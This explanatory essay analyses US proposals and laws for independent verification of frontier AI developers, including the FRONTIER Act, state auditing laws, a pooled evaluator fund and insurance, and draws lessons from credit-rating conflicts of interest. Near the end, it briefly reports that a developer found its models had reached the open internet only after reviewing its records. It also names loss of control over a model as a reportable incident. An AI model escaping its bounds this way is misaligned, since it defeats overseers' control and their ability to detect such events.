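Most current US schemes for checking AI developers would let the developer choose and pay the checker, the arrangement that inflated credit ratings. One proposal would take that choice away from developers, as the Gujarat reform did with factories, but no government has adopted it. Other laws punish developers for false statements, though they work better on claims about facts than on judgements about danger. Evidence from finance is a weaker guide to claims about catastrophic risks, because there is no record of outcomes to check those claims against.

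### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

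The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies this rule to developers that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. These are its main terms:

- The developer would choose an IVO from those with a licence from the Department of Commerce, and in practice would pay it too.
- At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer was doing enough to prevent catastrophes. The government and the developer would get the report at the same time.
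- The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain why.
- A developer that misled the government in its official response to a report could pay up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.
- An IVO that knowingly misled readers could lose its licence. Nobody could sue it over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

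Credit rating agencies were in a similar position to independent verification organizations (IVOs) after a 1975 SEC rule made their ratings compulsory, and the quality of Moody's ratings seems to have fallen afterwards. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, expects competition and the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers careful. But competition from Fitch made credit ratings worse, and AI developers could take their fees to a more generous IVO, as borrowers did with rating agencies.

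The threat to an IVO's licence is also one-sided. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill has no matching rule for an IVO that raises false alarms. Credit ratings became lower but less informative after the Dodd-Frank Act exposed agencies to a similarly one-sided risk of lawsuits. An IVO could likewise protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

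Honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether a model passes, because the bill treats a catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.5%. One IVO might sincerely put the chance at 0.2% and another at 1%. A developer that knew their general views could hire the first without asking it to change its estimate.

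In other ways the bill improves on evaluators' current arrangements. Because the government would get each report directly, a developer couldn't read a bad one and then quietly withdraw. The Commerce Department could also order a further assessment to test an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges rechecked the auditors' readings in Gujarat. Gujarat dropped the rechecks once the trial was over, so the value of this power would depend heavily on how often the department used it.

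### State laws

Illinois has the strictest law so far. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must have an annual audit of catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't say who decides whether they qualify.

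California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI auditing laws on September 9. SB 813 lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but nobody has to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would be setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

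Connecticut passed a law in May creating a pilot programme with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in its favour if someone sues it. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have gone further and shielded such companies from liability.

Legal benefits of this kind would encourage developers to get checked, but would also give them a reason to want a certificate even if it was inaccurate. US life insurers have the same incentive with private credit ratings, which regulators now suspect are inflated. Connecticut's benefit is milder because a court can still decide how much weight to give the certificate.

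The federal bill could replace much of this. According to BillTrack50, another bill-tracking service, it would override state laws that place new auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on developers.

### Voluntary audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for private auditing of the leading developers. Auditors would see confidential information, check whether a developer's safety claims were true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practices in the industry. Government purchasing rules and insurers would encourage developers to take part.

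The plan includes several safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. A public-interest body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Standard contract terms would also make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. New York's 2008 agreement on fees for preliminary ratings had the same aim, but banks reportedly avoided the agencies they knew to be strict. Developers could do the same under standard terms as long as they could choose their auditors.

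Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for most leading systems, and the next level for the most advanced developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do that kind of audit. Many contributors to the proposal work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI, so they might gain from a larger market for audits.

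A much weaker form of voluntary auditing is already under way. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Its official name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt internal safety controls and hire an independent auditor to assess them, and a committee of its board would review the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

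The accord is not legally binding and names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the audits themselves (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company could therefore hire its auditor before deciding what standards the auditor would apply. If the auditor helped write those standards, it would later be judging its own advice.

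The financial record offers some support for voluntary checks. Moody's already charged borrowers for ratings before the SEC's 1975 rule, yet its ratings seem to have been more reliable then, possibly because investors could still ignore a careless agency. Customers and investors could also ignore a careless AI auditor, but only if they saw its reports, and they wouldn't see reports that went only to the company's board.

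### A fund that chooses the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would use the money to assign and pay IVOs. Neither the developers nor the IVOs would have any say in running the fund. A separate body would decide which organizations were qualified.

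Every evaluation would produce a public statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits. The full report would go to the developer and the oversight body. If a developer refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would settle the dispute, and the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would stop developers from getting a good result by withholding bad evidence. IVOs couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate, because that business can create a conflict of interest.

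Some bodies already work in some of these ways. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but the agency decides whether to approve them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, collects compulsory fees from those companies. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over what users may post, through a trust that Meta can't revoke. That protects the money Meta has already paid in, initially $130 million over six years, but Meta decides whether to add more. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes payment compulsory.

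This proposal resembles the Gujarat trial and the ratings board in the Franken amendment. It deals more directly than any other current proposal with the incentive to please whoever does the hiring. The evidence is still indirect, because Congress dropped the Franken plan and the Gujarat trial changed four things at once.

Having an administrator assign evaluators would help less if they all made the same mistakes, such as underestimating the same danger. Kalkar and colleagues say few people are qualified to evaluate advanced AI, and many of them share social circles and ideas with developers' staff. Two of the paper's authors work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI, so they have an interest in guaranteed funding for such work. But their proposal would also remove evaluators' power to negotiate with their own clients, so it doesn't only serve that interest.

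### Making developers buy insurance

The Institute for Law and AI wants developers to carry liability insurance instead. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which sets out the institute's case, objects that IVOs would depend on the developers that select and pay them. An insurer would also depend on the developer's fees, but it would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk, and lose the client if it overestimated the risk and charged too much. Insurers would therefore have a reason to avoid both errors, unlike rating agencies that mainly fear lawsuits over defaults.

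The obvious objection is that insurers lack data on losses. They can price car insurance because drivers have millions of accidents, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale these laws address. Suppose six developers had each operated for four years without one. Even if each developer had a constant 12% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The fair price of $1 billion of cover for one developer could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $120 million a year.

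Some insurers already seem wary. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies. Fathom says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that insurers have little basis for covering AI evaluators, partly because the law doesn't settle who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm.

Insurers can badly misjudge new risks even when their own money is at stake. Before 2008, the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities far too cheaply, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to rescue it with a loan of up to $85 billion. Yet the price of such protection also gave an earlier warning about subprime bonds than S&P's ratings did. That warning was possible because traders had seen large numbers of homeowners miss payments. Insurers would have no comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe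 until it was too late.

Developers could also shop around for insurance. The insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk would usually offer the lowest premium, so developers would tend to buy from whoever was most optimistic. Experienced insurers know this and add a margin for error, but they would have to guess the size of that margin too.

Every policy also has a limit. An insurer providing $10 billion of cover would lose the same amount whether an accident caused $10 billion or $1 trillion of damage. It would have good reason to make accidents less likely, but little reason to stop a very large one from getting worse. Insurance is therefore more promising for frequent, moderate harms, which would also supply the missing data.

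The table compares the schemes that involve an outside checker.

| Scheme | Status | Who must take part | What limits the developer's choice of checker | Closest financial arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | The largest developers | The checker needs a federal licence | Rating agencies after the SEC's 1975 rule |
| Illinois law | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Large developers | The auditor must be competent and financially independent | Compulsory audits of company accounts |
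| California SB 813 | Enacted | Nobody | The state designates qualified IVOs | Recognized rating agencies, if nobody had to use them |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted | Nobody | The state approves up to five IVOs | Ratings that bring a legal benefit |
| White House accord | Six companies signed | Nobody | No named auditors | Issuer-pays before the 1975 rule |
| Pooled fund | Proposal | Developers whose systems need checking | An administrator assigns the IVO | The Franken amendment |
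| Compulsory insurance | Proposal | Developers | The insurer must accept the risk | Protection against losses on bonds |

### Punishing false statements

Governments can also hold developers responsible for their claims without requiring outside verification. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion works out to $1 million about every eight minutes, so bad publicity would probably deter a developer more than the fine.

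A statement is exempt from SB 53 if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Developers need some protection like this, or they would say as little as possible. But the exemption means that the law, like the rule that stock analysts must certify that their stated views are honest, deals better with lies than with sincere optimism. Wording that is literally true would also be difficult to judge. If a developer called a speed-up "less than a factor of 2" when its best estimate was 1.97, a court would have to decide how readers were likely to understand the phrase.

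The FRONTIER Act has a narrower rule. It would forbid developers to knowingly convey a false impression in the reports they publish when they release a model, but not in an executive's interview or blog post. If the act also displaced SB 53, some misleading safety claims would become harder to punish.

US securities law is stricter about what companies tell investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material error or omission in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. This applies to Anthropic's share-offering documents. Opinions get more protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important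 facts about the basis for it.

The threat of investor lawsuits seems to make companies disclose more. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Courts have let investors sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true. This may be why Anthropic later added that it had already failed once to notice an acceleration in its research.

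A company can list every danger without telling readers which ones are likely. It has little to lose by saying that something "could" happen, but it might be sued for leaving it out. If every AI company warns of a catastrophe in similar words, investors can't use the warnings to tell a careful company from a reckless one.

Securities law also protects shareholders, not everyone whom AI might harm. Investors usually sue after bad news makes a share price fall. If a developer understated how quickly AI was speeding up its research, revealing the truth might raise the price, and investors who kept their shares would have no loss to claim.

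### Where the comparison with finance weakens

Researchers could measure inflated credit ratings because thousands of companies have defaulted. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so an evaluator could be too lenient for years without anyone finding out. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke licences would be much weaker for the same reason. A regulator could punish an IVO for skipping a test or breaking its own procedures, but could rarely show that it had misjudged the level of risk.

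Evaluators also lack settled standards. Accountants check a company's books against published rules, but Fathom found that AI evaluators usually agree on criteria with each client. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the proposal for a common fund, told Fathom that she helps clients define good performance "a hundred percent of the time". This may make the test more useful to the client, but it also gives the client influence over the test and makes the result hard to compare with another evaluator's.

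There are very few large developers, so an evaluator would depend heavily on each one. An IVO with two clients would lose half its business if one left, whereas a rating agency with thousands of corporate clients would lose very little. The closest comparison in finance is the market for mortgage-related securities, where a few banks supplied much of the agencies' work. Ratings of ordinary company bonds, which were only slightly inflated in the 1970s, may therefore make private verification look safer than it would be.

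In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were serious and a few companies dominated the industry. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave more routine audits to private firms under public supervision. They compared the systems governments have chosen but did not measure which worked best. Still, a public evaluator would not need to win a developer's business, although a large country might have to employ hundreds of people.

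Secrecy is a problem in both credit rating and AI, but it matters more in AI. Borrowers show rating agencies confidential plans, but investors eventually learn whether a bond defaulted. With AI, the confidential evidence may be the only evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let officials see unredacted reports and challenge excessive redactions, but it would exempt the documents that developers and IVOs give the government from freedom-of-information requests. Independent scientists would still have to rely on the redacted versions.

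AI models also change much faster than most companies' finances. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit could become misleading within days or weeks, and Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version the IVO examined. If a developer released a major update every two months, a report issued every six months on one version would be out of date for most of the time before the next report. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by having IVOs assess the developer's safety practices, which change more slowly than its models. An IVO would also have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that an earlier conclusion no longer held.

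### Claims that evaluators can score now

Evaluators can check many claims about AI now, even if they can't check claims about catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating questions that evaluators know how to measure from those that still lack a reliable method. Suppose a developer says its safety filter misses only 0.5% of dangerous requests. In a test of 2,000 requests like those in the claim, the filter should miss about 10. If it missed 40, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

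Incident reports could provide another record. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. Each year from 2028, the Commerce Department would send Congress and the president aggregated, anonymous information about these incidents. Officials could ask developers and evaluators to forecast incidents, then compare the forecasts with what happened.

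The Brier score is one way to score such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose three evaluators each forecast ten possible incidents, two of which happen.

| Evaluator's forecast for each incident | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (2 × 0.95² + 8 × 0.05²) / 10 | 0.18 |
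| 20% | (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.16 |
| 60% | (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.32 |

The score penalizes both complacency and false alarms, as Gujarat's bonus for accurate readings did. With only ten forecasts, luck could explain the small difference between the first two evaluators' scores. Several hundred forecasts about ordinary incidents would give a much better idea of who was reliable.

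Incident counts can mislead, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more problems than one that doesn't. Anthropic, for example, only discovered that its models had reached the open internet when it reviewed its records. If regulators treated a high count as a sign of carelessness, developers would have a reason to search less. Independent tests for incidents that developers missed would reduce this problem.

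An evaluator who forecasts small incidents well may still misjudge a catastrophe, which could have different causes. Scoring some claims could also shift exaggeration to claims that aren't scored. Stock analysts' bias showed mainly in their long-term projections. AI companies might similarly become careful about error rates and incidents but remain too optimistic about risks that nobody can score.
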